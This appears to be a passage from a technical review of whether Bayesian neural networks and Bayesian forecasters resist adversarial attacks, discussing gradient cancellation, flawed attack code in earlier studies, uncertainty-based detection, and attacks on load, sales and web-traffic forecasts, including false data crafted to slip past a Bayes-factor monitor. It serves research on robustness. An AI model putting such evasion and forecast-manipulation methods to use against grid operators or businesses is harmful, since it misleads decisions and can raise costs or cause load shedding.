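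### Why weaknesses might cancel

Suppose that two electricity meters on the same cable always show the same value, and that a forecaster takes both readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, as inputs. Every forecast of the form

$$f(x) = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + a\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

fits the training data equally well, whatever the value of $a$, because $x_1 - x_2$ was always zero. An attacker who raises one reading by a unit and lowers the other by a unit moves the forecast by $2a$. Ordinary training settles on one value of $a$, and if that value is 3, the forecast moves by 6 units. A Bayesian posterior contains many values. If the prior favours neither sign, $a = 3$ and $a = -3$ are equally probable, and the averaged forecast doesn't move at all.

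This protection doesn't require randomness. A single network with $a = 0$ would be just as safe, and a common training penalty on large weights would lead to $a = 0$.

Carbone and colleagues extend the idea to neural networks. They assume that the data lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, as the meter readings lie on a line in a plane. They also assume unlimited training data, extremely wide networks trained to convergence, and a prior that does not favour one network over another that fits equally well.

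Under these conditions, every sampled network fits the data perfectly, so its loss is zero everywhere on the surface. Moving along the surface can't raise the loss, so any gradient must point away from it. If the data filled the whole input space, no direction would lead off the surface, and a gradient attack would fail on any fully trained network, Bayesian or not.

The data all lie on the surface, so they don't determine what a network does away from it. Carbone and colleagues show that if a network has a non-zero gradient at some point on the surface, another set of weights gives the same predictions on the surface but the opposite gradient at that point. To construct the second network, they add a function to the first that is zero on the surface and reverses the gradient at the chosen point. A wide enough network can represent the sum.

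Both networks fit the data equally well, so they have the same posterior weight and their gradients cancel. Carbone and colleagues conclude that

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(x, w)\big] = 0$$

where $L$ is the loss. An attacker who averages the gradients of many sampled networks is then left with no direction to follow, even though each network has a weakness of its own.

The final step has a gap because even if each network has an opposite, the opposites might not balance when averaged over the whole posterior. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2025), a later article by largely the same team, describes the 2020 result as a conjecture and proves it differently. The proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values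 at any set of inputs follow a joint bell curve. It requires the data surface to be flat.

### What cancellation leaves behind

Averaging the sampled networks' gradients removes only the parts that differ. Suppose two sampled networks have gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Each gradient has a length of about 3.2, but their average is (0, 1), with a length of 1. If the gradients are (3, 1) and (3, −1) instead, the average is (3, 0), with a length of 3, and the model is almost as easy to attack as either network alone.

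In the idealised limit, no shared part remains, but a real posterior comes from limited data, a network of limited width and an approximate inference method. If variational inference produces a narrow distribution of weights around one good solution, the sampled networks will be similar and will probably share most of their weaknesses.

The theorem also does not rule out gradient attacks, because it covers only points on the data surface, and projected gradient descent usually starts from a random point nearby and moves further away. One example is a Gaussian process with a bell-shaped kernel, fitted to noiseless data that fill a flat surface. At distance $d$ from the surface, its mean prediction is the clean prediction multiplied by $\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, where $\ell$ is the distance over which the function is assumed to vary. The slope is zero on the surface, but an attacker who takes a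 first step off it in any direction has a slope to follow. The prediction shrinks by 0.5% at a distance of $0.1\ell$, by 12% at $0.5\ell$ and by 39% at $\ell$.

### The experiments on digits and clothing

Carbone and colleagues tested their theory on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They drew increasing numbers of networks from each posterior and averaged their loss gradients on 1,000 test images. With 100 networks, the averages were close to zero, although the individual gradients were not. The averages shrank faster with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than with variational inference, as the theory suggests.

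They then attacked 500 images from each set, changing each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaging gradients over 250 sampled networks. For comparison, they randomly moved every pixel up or down by 0.1.

| Accuracy under attack | Random change | One-step attack | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
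| Fashion-MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random changes did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that the gradients had vanished. However, Athalye and colleagues list the same pattern as a sign of hidden gradients, because it means that harmful perturbations exist and the gradient attacks missed them. Rounding would also produce these numbers. Both attacks use the sign of the gradient, which is computed as zero when the gradient is exactly zero, so a gradient that has rounded down to zero leaves the pixel unchanged. Networks of this kind were about 95% accurate on unattacked MNIST images and about 90% accurate on Fashion-MNIST, close to several of the figures under attack.

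In a separate comparison on MNIST, a variational Bayesian network kept 89.8% accuracy under projected gradient descent, while an ordinary network kept 1.5% and an average of 100 separately trained networks kept 0.3%. Carbone and colleagues concluded that averaging alone is not enough and that the posterior matters. They also compared more than a thousand networks and found that, with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the more accurate networks were more robust to the one-step attack. With variational inference and ordinary training, robustness tended to fall as accuracy rose.

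They acknowledged that no real network reaches the theory's idealised limit, and that they had no rigorous way to tell how close a given network comes to it.

### When the attacker and the user draw different networks

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, study the mismatch between the samples used for the attack and those used for the prediction. The attacker computes a perturbation $\delta^A$ on one set of samples, $A$, and the user then predicts with a new set, $I$. If the two sets give different gradients, the perturbation's direction isn't quite the best one for attacking the networks that make the prediction.

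Suppose both sets classify the clean input $x$ correctly as class $y$. For a classifier whose class scores are linear in the input, the prediction survives the attack exactly when

$$\min_{c \neq y}\; \frac{f^I_y(x) - f^I_c(x)}{\big\|\nabla_x\big(f^I_y(x) - f^I_c(x)\big)\big\|_2 \,\cos\alpha_c} \;>\; \|\delta^A\|_2$$

The numerator is the margin by which the correct class's score exceeds that of another class $c$. The length of the gradient in the denominator is the fastest rate at which a change to the input can shrink that margin. The angle $\alpha_c$ is between the attacker's perturbation and the direction that shrinks the margin fastest. If the cosine is zero or negative, the perturbation doesn't bring class $c$ closer, and the fraction counts as infinite. The left-hand side is the distance to the nearest class boundary in the direction of the attack.

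For example, with a margin of 0.6 and a gradient of length 0.5, a perturbation aligned with the gradient needs a length of 1.2 to change the label. If the perturbation is 66° off, the cosine is 0.4 and the required length is 3.

Most networks aren't linear, so Däubener and Fischer also give a version of the condition for smooth networks. It adds $\tfrac{L}{2}\|\delta^A\|_2$ to the denominator, where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change with the input. This version is sufficient but not necessary for robustness. It was very conservative on Fashion-MNIST, where the share of images that met it fell towards zero as the perturbations grew. The linear condition matched the measured accuracy well for small perturbations.

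The condition explains why an attack gets stronger when the attacker averages more samples. The random part of the gradient shrinks, and the angle narrows. Däubener and Fischer conjecture that the angle widens when gradients vary more between samples and when the mean gradient is shorter. They supported this by simulating pairs of 1,000-dimensional random vectors.

The number of samples used for the prediction should make no difference. Using more narrows the angle but also shortens the prediction's gradient, and on average the two effects cancel. When the attack used 100 samples, a network with 60% dropout kept 47.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it predicted from one sample and 47.0% when it predicted from 100. The largest change was in a Fashion-MNIST network whose accuracy under attack rose from 44.7% to 48.0%, but its clean accuracy also rose by more than six points.

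Däubener and Fischer also argue that an attacker can't entirely remove the effect of randomness, because some angle remains even with unlimited attack samples. This is true for any single run, but their equations show that it doesn't protect the average. Suppose the mean gradient has length 1, each sampled network adds a random deviation of length 3 spread over thousands of directions, and the user predicts from 100 samples.

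| Attack samples | Cosine of the angle | Average fall in margin per unit of perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Unlimited | 0.96 | 1.00 |

An attacker with unlimited samples does as much damage on average as they would to a fixed network with the mean gradient. If the user predicted from one sample instead of 100, the cosine in the bottom row would drop to 0.32, an angle of about 72°. But that one network's gradient would be about 3.2 times as long as the mean gradient, so the average damage would still be 1.00. The remaining angle only measures how much more damage an attacker could do if they knew in advance which samples the user would draw.

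In experiments, the more variable of two similar networks was more robust. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 47.0% with 60% dropout and 42.8% with 30% dropout. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 36.5% for a network trained by variational inference and 48.0% for one with the same architecture, trained by a method that left its weights more variable. However, the more variable network in each pair also had a shorter mean gradient. For the dropout networks, the reported spread of the gradients rounds to zero at both rates, so the shorter mean gradient may explain more of the difference than the randomness does. Both comparisons were between random networks, so they don't show whether a random network is more robust than an ordinary one.

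### Retesting the Bayesian classifiers

Feng and colleagues made that comparison using Bayesian classifiers trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, dropout, ordinary variational inference and function-space variational inference. They used a four-layer convolutional network and the larger ResNet-18, with MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 as datasets. Clean accuracy was above 99% on MNIST and between 92% and 95% on the other two.

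The attacks were the one-step gradient-sign attack and projected gradient descent with 40 steps. The attacker knew the whole model and drew ten sampled networks at each step, while the defender averaged 100 sampled networks for each prediction. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent, with ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and the smaller network for the other two datasets.

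| | MNIST, one step | MNIST, 40 steps | Fashion, one step | Fashion, 40 steps | CIFAR-10, one step | CIFAR-10, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 21.4 | 0.6 | 32.8 | 6.7 | – | – |
| Dropout | 10.2 | 0.5 | 18.5 | 5.4 | 26.5 | 4.2 |
| Variational inference | 2.6 | 0.6 | 14.0 | 5.5 | 37.2 | 5.3 |
| Function-space variational inference | 41.9 | 0.6 | 23.9 | 5.5 | 43.9 | 5.2 |
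| Ordinary network | 37.2 | 1.1 | 34.7 | 8.0 | 24.0 | 4.7 |

Under the 40-step attack, every network scored below the 10% accuracy expected from random guessing, and the Bayesian networks did no better than the ordinary ones. Under the one-step attack on CIFAR-10, a network trained with function-space variational inference kept 44% accuracy, compared with 24% for an ordinary network. A researcher who used only the one-step attack might have concluded that the model was robust.

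These budgets are large enough to break ordinary networks completely, so a modest Bayesian advantage could go unnoticed. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks with smaller budgets. Accuracy then varied widely with the random seed and the training settings, but they still found no marked advantage for the Bayesian networks.

### Errors in the earlier attacks

Feng and colleagues also examined the published code behind earlier claims of robustness. They found that Carbone and colleagues' attack computed the gradient of each sampled network's own loss and averaged those gradients. It should have averaged the networks' predictions first, then computed the loss of that average and taken its gradient. The two procedures give different gradients because the loss isn't linear in the prediction.

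Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, had already worked out the correct gradient for a classifier. If network $i$ gives the correct class a probability $p_i$ and its own loss has gradient $g_i$, then

$$\nabla_x L(\bar f(x)) = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, g_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Suppose an attack has already fooled half the sampled networks, so that they give the correct class a probability of 0.01, while the other half still give it 0.9. The correct formula puts about 99% of the weight on the networks not yet fooled. A plain average splits the weight equally, so half of it goes to networks that are already wrong.

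A second, numerical error occurred because the networks' scores were so large that converting them into probabilities caused an overflow, and the gradient came out as zero for a large fraction of images. This fits Carbone's results, where the gradient attacks did less damage than random changes.

The code also applied softmax twice. Softmax turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities, and the attack software applied it again to those probabilities. With ten classes, the second application turns a prediction of 100% for one class into 23%. According to Feng and colleagues, the flatter probabilities weaken the attack.

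After correcting these errors, Feng and colleagues attacked networks of the same kind on MNIST. Accuracy under projected gradient descent was 2.2% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.07% with variational inference, whereas Carbone and colleagues had reported 97.0% and 93.8%. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the new attack appears to have used a budget of 0.3 and the original budget was 0.1. The Fashion-MNIST results are easier to compare, since both teams used 0.1. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% accuracy, and Feng and colleagues found 6.7%. The two networks had different architectures, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 76 points.

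Other defences had similar problems. Zhang and colleagues (2021) added a penalty during training to make Bayesian networks more robust, but their attack used the gradient of only one randomly drawn network at each step, and its step size was thousands of times larger than the budget. Correcting these faults lowered accuracy under projected gradient descent from 11.4% to 4.2% on MNIST at a budget of 0.16.

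Feng and colleagues dispute the claim that real networks are close enough to the infinite limit to benefit from it, but not the theory of the limit itself. Their evidence is strong for the approximate methods used in practice but weaker for exact posteriors, because their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network had only about 100,000 weights and the run they describe kept 100 samples after discarding the first 100. Such a short run may not have explored the posterior properly. The same doubt applies to Carbone's runs, which kept a few hundred samples.

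Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) still report that Bayesian networks are robust, and that they also resist attacks that don't use gradients. This test is relevant because vanishing gradients don't affect such attacks. But a failed gradient-free attack can't show that a network is robust if a gradient attack with the same budget succeeds. The journal accepted the article in March 2024, so its 2025 date isn't evidence that it was a reply to Feng and colleagues.

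*Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) instead builds resistance to perturbations into the training objective. Feng and colleagues found two of the same errors in its attack code. They report that correcting them would reduce accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST from 40% to about 6% for a network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They also object that, with the changed objective, the result no longer approximates the true posterior. The errors don't invalidate the paper's certificates, which are proofs about all perturbations within a budget and don't rely on an attack having failed.

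### Can uncertainty reveal an attack?

A Bayesian neural network that gives a wrong answer under attack might still have high uncertainty. Rawat and colleagues tested this on MNIST with four approximate Bayesian methods, including dropout and variational inference. They computed a one-step attack using an average over 100 sampled networks. Accuracy dropped quickly as the perturbations grew, so the networks were not robust, but their uncertainty rose.

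Rawat and colleagues measured uncertainty in three ways. Predictive entropy is high when the averaged probabilities are spread over several classes. The variation ratio is the share of sampled networks that disagree with the most common answer. Mutual information is high when individual networks are confident but disagree with each other, which points to uncertainty about the weights rather than to an ambiguous image. All three measures rose under attack, much as they did when the researchers added random noise to the images. They also rose when the researchers computed the perturbations on an ordinary network and transferred them. The researchers concluded that an attack detector could be based on uncertainty.

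Their attacker never tried to keep the uncertainty low. Feng and colleagues tested uncertainty-based detection against stronger attacks, using a set of half clean and half attacked images. They rejected the images with the most uncertain predictions and measured accuracy on the rest, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the network gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first scores 12.5%.

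Against the one-step attack on MNIST, the four methods scored between 75% and 89%, which agrees with Rawat and colleagues. Against 40 steps of projected gradient descent, dropout and the two variational methods scored between 25% and 39%. These scores were worse than random because the networks were more certain about the attacked images than about the clean ones, even though the attack targeted only accuracy. A two-stage attack used 40 steps to make the network wrong and another 40 to make it certain. This lowered the scores of the two variational methods to 20% and 18%, but the dropout score rose slightly to 27%.

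Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better. It scored 63% against projected gradient descent on MNIST and 60% against the two-stage attack, so its uncertainty was still of some use as a warning. On Fashion-MNIST the scores were 48% and 41%, slightly worse than random. Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing, which is a little too strong for the MNIST result. But Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is also the hardest method to use on a large network.

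Feng and colleagues found more coding errors in an earlier study that had supported detection on photographs of cats and dogs. One error clipped brightness values, which ranged up to 255, to between 0 and 1. This made all the noisy comparison images look nearly the same and the network wrongly certain about them. After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, the detector did no better than chance.

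### Which steps apply to forecasting?

The cancellation argument formally covers regression, because it allows squared error and a single numerical output. But with squared error, a vanishing loss gradient is not evidence that the forecast is robust. For a target $y$, the gradient is $2(f - y)\nabla_x f$, which is zero wherever the forecast fits perfectly, however sensitive the forecast is to its inputs. In the two-meter example with $a = 3$, the loss gradient is zero at every training point, yet an attacker can still move the forecast by 6 units. Checking robustness therefore requires the gradient of the mean forecast itself.

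Cancellation could still make the mean forecast less sensitive in directions where the training data doesn't vary, but not in directions where the forecast should respond. A slightly altered image of a 7 is still a 7, so the correct label stays constant along the data surface, whereas the correct forecast changes along it. If demand last week had been 5% higher, a good forecaster would predict more for tomorrow. An attacker who raises the whole record by 5% creates a plausible history, and every sampled network responds to it in roughly the same way because they all learned that response from the data. In the two-meter example, raising both readings by one unit raises the forecast by one unit, whatever the value of $a$.

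A perfect fit is also a less realistic assumption for forecasts. Future demand depends partly on events that the history doesn't record, so even an ideal forecaster makes errors. Random variation in the readings also scatters real histories around any thin surface they might otherwise lie on. Because neighbouring readings are strongly correlated, some directions may still have very little data, but they may not account for most of an attacker's options.

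Däubener and Fischer's margins and class boundaries have no direct counterpart in regression. A forecaster's user could set a tolerance $\tau$ instead, the largest shift that would do no harm. For a linear forecaster, an attack would stay within the tolerance in the harmful direction as long as

$$\|\delta^A\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{\tau}{\|\nabla_x f^I(x)\|_2\,\cos\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is now the angle between the perturbation and the direction that moves the forecast fastest towards harm. With 168 hourly readings, each weighted +0.05 or −0.05, the gradient has a length of about 0.65. A perfectly aligned attacker would then need to change each reading by about 0.6 kilowatts to move the forecast by 5. The effect of the attacker's sample count carries over, as does the result that the user's sample count makes no difference on average.

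All of the coding errors except the double softmax, which can only occur in classifiers, can also affect tests of forecasters. With squared error, an attacker who averages the sampled networks' loss gradients is maximising the average error of the individual forecasts, which includes the variance between them. The attack may then spread the forecasts apart instead of moving their mean, which would make the averaged forecast look more robust than it is.

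Detecting attacks on forecasts would also work differently. Rawat and colleagues note that in regression, low confidence appears as high variance in the predictive distribution. A strong attack on a classifier tends to lower the uncertainty as a side effect, because pushing the probability of a wrong class towards 100% makes the prediction look certain. Moving a forecast's mean doesn't automatically shrink its variance. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to include the variance in the objective, as the two-stage attack did with entropy, and could estimate its gradient from the same sampled networks. Keeping the variance low might use up part of the perturbation budget, but experiments on images can't show how much.

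## Has Bayesian learning protected forecasting models?

Grid operators forecast electricity load, the total demand on the network, to decide which power stations to run. In *Robust Load Forecasting towards Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Learning* (online 2022, in print 2023), Zhou, Ding and colleagues make the most direct claim that Bayesian learning protects a neural forecaster. The paper's abstract reports a proof that a Bayesian training method makes load forecasts more robust against various attack objectives without making them less accurate. The full method is slow, so they also propose an approximation that trains faster. In their experiments, the approximation was more robust than four recent methods for robust forecasting and stayed accurate without an attack.

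The abstract gives no error figures or attack budget and doesn't name the four rival methods, so readers can't tell from it how much protection the method gives. The proof covers the full method under ideal conditions, while the experiments test the approximation. Carbone and colleagues had a similar gap between their idealised theorem and the networks they trained, and their experimental support disappeared once Feng and colleagues corrected the attacks.

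The abstract also leaves unclear whether the finished forecaster is random. A "Bayesian training method" could produce a forecaster that draws new weights for every prediction, one that averages a fixed set of sampled networks, or one that keeps a single set of weights. An attacker is uncertain about the next forecast only if the weights are redrawn. If either of the other two versions is more robust, training must have produced a less sensitive function, as with the two-meter forecaster that settles on $a = 0$. The abstract does not specify whether the attacks averaged over the weights.

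### Attacking a regression model with sampled weights

In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) designed attacks that average over the model's possible weights. They tested these attacks mainly on regression, which predicts a number from a list of inputs. A one-step forecaster does the same with past readings as the inputs, but the experiments used data on wines, buildings and house prices instead of time series.

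The first attack pushes the model's mean prediction $\mu(x')$ for the altered input $x'$ towards a target $G$. The gradient of the squared distance is

$$\nabla J(x') = 2\,\big(\mu(x') - G\big)\,\nabla\mu(x')$$

Both $\mu$ and its gradient are averages over the posterior, so the attacker has to estimate each from samples. Arce and colleagues use a separate set of samples for each, because errors shared between the two estimates would bias their product.

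Feng and colleagues found that earlier attacks on image classifiers averaged the gradients of each sampled network's own error instead. A small example shows how much this mistake can weaken an attack on a regression model. Suppose the forecast is $wx$, the latest reading $x$ is 10, and the weight $w$ has a posterior mean of 0.8 and standard deviation of 0.3. The mean forecast is 8, and the attacker wants to raise it to 12.

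| | Gradient at $x = 10$ | Reading where the attack stops | Mean forecast there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the mean forecast | −6.4 | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| Average error of the sampled forecasts | −4.6 | 13.2 | 10.5 |

The second attack stops about a third short of its target, even with unlimited budget and draws. This is because the error it minimises includes the spread between the sampled forecasts, which grows as the reading rises.

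Arce and colleagues attacked Bayesian linear regressions on real data, with the target set at twice the average outcome. The typical distance between the prediction and the target fell from 5.94 to 1.39 for wine quality at an attack budget of 0.5, and from 2.27 to 0.36 for Californian house prices at a budget of 0.2.

Those budgets may be larger than they look. In a test on synthetic data with two inputs, whose true coefficients were −1 and 2, a perturbation of length 0.3 reportedly moved the mean prediction from −0.5 to 3. That is a shift of 3.5, but with those coefficients a perturbation of that length can shift the prediction by at most about 0.7. The reported figures would roughly fit if each input were scaled so that its full range equalled one unit, which would make 0.3 a substantial change.

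They also attacked a very small Bayesian neural network, with three hidden units and weights sampled by a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. In the scenario, a winery misreports a wine's chemical measurements to a rating agency. At a budget of 0.5, the attack raised the model's expected value for the wine from about 1.4 to the target of 3. A one-step attack needed a larger budget and was less stable.

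The target is implausible, though. The value formula is $\exp(y^2/100)$ for a wine of quality $y$, less production costs. Ignoring those costs, a value of 3 needs a quality of about 10.5, and the scores in the data run from 3 to 8. An agency that checked whether predictions fell within the scale would catch this attack without any Bayesian methods. Sampling the weights didn't stop the attacker from moving the prediction a long way, but the experiment doesn't show whether sampling reduced the damage, because there was no ordinary network of the same size for comparison.

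Another approach is to change the posterior itself, which ordinarily favours weights that fit the recorded data. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) introduces a posterior that takes the adversary's perturbations into account, and it was more robust than the ordinary one on real and synthetic data. The extra robustness came from including the attack in the inference, much as adversarial training includes it in the training of an ordinary network. If the training method of Zhou and colleagues does something similar, its success would be weak evidence that Bayesian learning alone protects a model.

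### Moving the error bars

The attacks on image classifiers left open how much of the budget an attacker would need to keep a forecast's uncertainty low. Linear regression gives a partial answer. If the outcome has constant noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of a prediction is

$$x^\top \Lambda^{-1} x + \sigma^2$$

where $\Lambda^{-1}$ describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. The attacker can change only the first term. In the two-input example above, with 700 training observations and a noise variance of 1, the first term is roughly $\|x\|^2/700$. Even an input three standard deviations from the centre adds only about 1% to the variance. The attacker can therefore move the mean within the ordinary range of the data and leave the error bars almost unchanged, at no extra cost.

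This may not carry over to DeepAR, which computes its standard deviation from the history. An attack on DeepAR's mean could also change the standard deviation, and the attacker would then have to control both.

Arce and colleagues built a second attack, in which the attacker specifies a whole target distribution, with its own mean and variance, and minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between it and the model's prediction. The gradient is a ratio of two posterior averages, and a ratio estimated from a limited number of samples is wrong on average. To remove this bias, the attack starts with a rough estimate from a few samples and adds randomly chosen corrections. Each correction is the difference between the estimate from a larger batch and the average of the estimates from its two halves, divided by the probability of choosing that batch size. This weighting makes the expected total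 equal the exact gradient.

They first tried to quadruple the variance of a linear regression's prediction without changing its mean. For the reason just given, they expected little success with a large training set, so they used only ten observations. Most perturbations then moved the inputs away from the training data, where the model was less certain. But for a point in the middle of the data, the attack still couldn't raise the variance all the way to the target.

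For the wine network, the target distribution had twice the original mean and four times the variance. With a budget of 0.7, the attack raised the predicted probability of a quality above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9, and noticeably raised the variance. An attacker who wanted to avoid suspicion would target the original variance instead. The method allows this, but all the regression experiments used a larger target variance.

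### A Bayesian forecaster that is not a neural network

A Bayesian dynamic model describes a series by a few hidden quantities, such as its current level and slope, and updates a probability distribution over them, the posterior, after every observation. Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, attacked two such models. The models learn from the same recent readings they use to forecast, so false readings change the posterior as well as the forecast.

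The attacker cares about the user's decision, not the size of the forecast error. In one example, an advertising company has counted connections to a web page for 500 time steps and must decide whether to place an advertisement that will appear at step 550. The advertisement costs 100 and earns 0.95 per viewer, so it pays only if the expected number of connections exceeds about 105. The model predicts around 80, which implies an expected loss of 24. An insider who wants the company to buy anyway can add fake connections during the last 20 steps.

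The company also monitors its model for signs of failure. At each step it computes a Bayes factor, the probability that the model gave to the new observation divided by the probability that an alternative model gave to it:

$$H_t = \frac{p(y_t \mid D_{t-1})}{p_A(y_t \mid D_{t-1})}, \qquad V_t = H_t \min(1, V_{t-1})$$

A low $H_t$ means that the model predicted the observation poorly. The running score $V_t$ is the product of recent Bayes factors, so it also detects a series of slightly poor predictions. With an alarm threshold of 0.1, a single Bayes factor of 0.05 sets off the alarm at once. Seven Bayes factors of 0.7 in a row also set it off, because they bring the score down to 0.08.

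The insider looks for false data that keep the lowest value of $V_t$ as high as possible while making the advertisement look worthwhile. Naveiro used simulated annealing, which makes random changes to the false data, keeps the best version found, and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. This method needs no gradient, so it can handle whole-number counts.

The attack succeeded with a small number of added connections, raising the forecast above 105 while the monitor's score stayed close to its original value. A rough calculation shows why a few connections can be enough. The forecast at step 550 has to rise by about 25. If the model simply extended a straight line, a false trend starting at step 480 would have 70 steps to grow and would need to add only 0.36 connections per step. By step 500 the insider would be adding about seven connections. The model assumes a Poisson count,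 which at an average of 80 varies by about nine from one step to the next even without an attack. The real model would not adjust to a new slope immediately, so the actual attack probably needed somewhat more.

The second example is a supermarket deciding how many units of a product to stock for a weekend. It weighs the profit from selling another unit against the loss from having one left over, so its order depends on a quantile of predicted demand. If a sale earns 3 and a leftover unit loses 1, it should stock the 75th percentile of predicted demand. An attacker can lower that order by reducing the predicted mean or, when the percentile is above the median, by making the predicted spread too small.

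On the original data, the best order was 136 units. The attacker altered three weeks of sales records, which reduced the best order to 116 units without triggering the monitor. The false records lowered weekend sales gradually, so the model's forecasts adjusted to the decline. Naveiro describes the goal as a cut of 20%, but the figures correspond to 20 units, or 15%.

When the attacker instead minimised the Euclidean norm of the change in the data, the order also fell to 116, but the false data would have triggered the monitor. The smallest change was therefore not the least suspicious, so tests that use a norm budget to measure stealth may leave out larger but smoother changes that the user is less likely to notice.

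Neither model gained protection from being Bayesian. The company acts on a mean and the supermarket on a distribution of demand, and the attacker can work out how the mean and the distribution depend on the history because that dependence is fixed. The Bayesian monitor gave some protection, but only against an attacker who ignored it. Naveiro gives the attacker large advantages, including full knowledge of the model, the user's costs and all the real observations before choosing the false ones. An attacker working live would have to alter each reading before seeing the next. The two examples don't show whether a non-Bayesian forecaster would have been easier or harder to fool.

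### Detecting attacks on a power grid

Efatinasab, Sinigaglia and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Fault Zone Prediction in Smart Grids With Bayesian Neural Networks*, use Bayesian uncertainty as a warning signal in a network that predicts which zone of an electricity grid contains a fault. This is classification, not forecasting, although the data come from power systems rather than photographs. The network identified the zone with up to 95.8% accuracy.

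The detector separated normal inputs from white-box attacks with a mean accuracy of 89.1% using predictive entropy and 98.1% using mutual information. Mutual information may do better because it leaves out the ambiguity of the input itself. After an alarm, the operator still has to find the fault some other way.

Even 98.1% accuracy may not be enough if attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 were an attack and the detector were equally accurate on normal and attacked inputs, it would raise about 19 false alarms for every attack it detected. This matters because Efatinasab and colleagues set out partly to reduce false alarms.

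The abstract doesn't name the attacks or say whether any also tried to keep the network's uncertainty low, as Feng and colleagues' two-stage attack on image classifiers did. Arce and colleagues directly attacked the uncertainty of a Bayesian network trained on handwritten digits. The network normally showed low entropy on digits and high entropy on letters, which it had never seen. Perturbations with a budget of 0.5 nearly removed the difference. Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering that of letters, so an attacker who needs an input to look normal has the harder task. The fault detector might still be useful, but a fair test would include attacks that target both the prediction and the uncertainty.

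### Why extreme weather is a different test

Some of the best results for Bayesian forecasters are for periods of unusual weather. Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids*, add three kinds of randomness to a transformer, a network that learns how heavily to weigh each part of its input. They leave dropout on at prediction time, draw some of the weights from a learned distribution, and add noise to the scores that set how much attention each part of the history gets. The model takes 168 hours of load, weather and calendar data and forecasts up to a week ahead.

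Debnath and Mia measured how often actual demand fell within their Bayesian model's 90% prediction interval. It did so 89.6% of the time during heatwaves and 90.1% during cold snaps, compared with 64.7% and 67.2% for a non-random recurrent network. They attribute the difference to Bayesian uncertainty, which widens the intervals for unfamiliar inputs. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from weight sampling, because the two models also have different architectures and the Bayesian one includes a final step that adjusts its intervals to match observed coverage.

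This is valuable to a grid operator preparing for a heatwave, but it is weak evidence about attacks, because in a real heatwave the temperature reading is correct and demand responds to it. An attacker can supply a false temperature, to which demand does not respond. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) showed that changing temperature inputs by a few degrees could push load forecasts up or down. In its simulations, the false forecasts raised operating costs and in some cases led to load shedding, where the operator cuts off some customers to keep the grid stable. According to *Dual-Objective Adversarial Attack on Wind Power Forecasting* (Liang, Liang and colleagues), wind-power forecasts have a similar weakness because they also rely on weather data.

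The same forecaster could handle a heatwave and fail under attack. Suppose, for example, that it adds 20 megawatts to its forecast for each degree above 25 °C, and widens its prediction interval only when the temperature is outside the usual range.

| | Temperature given to the model | Forecast, MW | 90% interval, MW | Actual demand, MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 25 °C | 1,000 | 950–1,050 | 1,000 |
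| Heatwave | 40 °C | 1,300 | 1,150–1,450 | 1,200 |
| Attack on an ordinary day | 28 °C | 1,060 | 1,010–1,110 | 1,000 |

The forecast error is larger in the heatwave, at 100 megawatts, but the interval is wide enough to include actual demand. The attack causes an error of only 60 megawatts, yet demand falls outside the interval, which stays narrow because 28 °C is common in the training data.

High coverage also doesn't show that a model resists attack, because a very wide interval can include actual demand even after an attacker has moved its centre a long way. An operator that buys reserve power according to the top of the interval would then pay for capacity it doesn't need. Adjusting the intervals on past data wouldn't prevent this, because forecast errors under natural conditions don't show how wrong an attacker could make the model.

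## What does adding noise to the input guarantee, and how much does it help?

A certificate is a proved bound on how much any perturbation up to a given size can change the forecast, including perturbations that no attack has found. Yoon and colleagues proved such a bound for probabilistic forecasters that add random noise to their input, and tested the method on DeepAR. The bound guarantees less than it seems to. In the tests, adding noise at prediction time helped a little, and adding it during training usually helped more.

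### Measuring a change in a whole forecast

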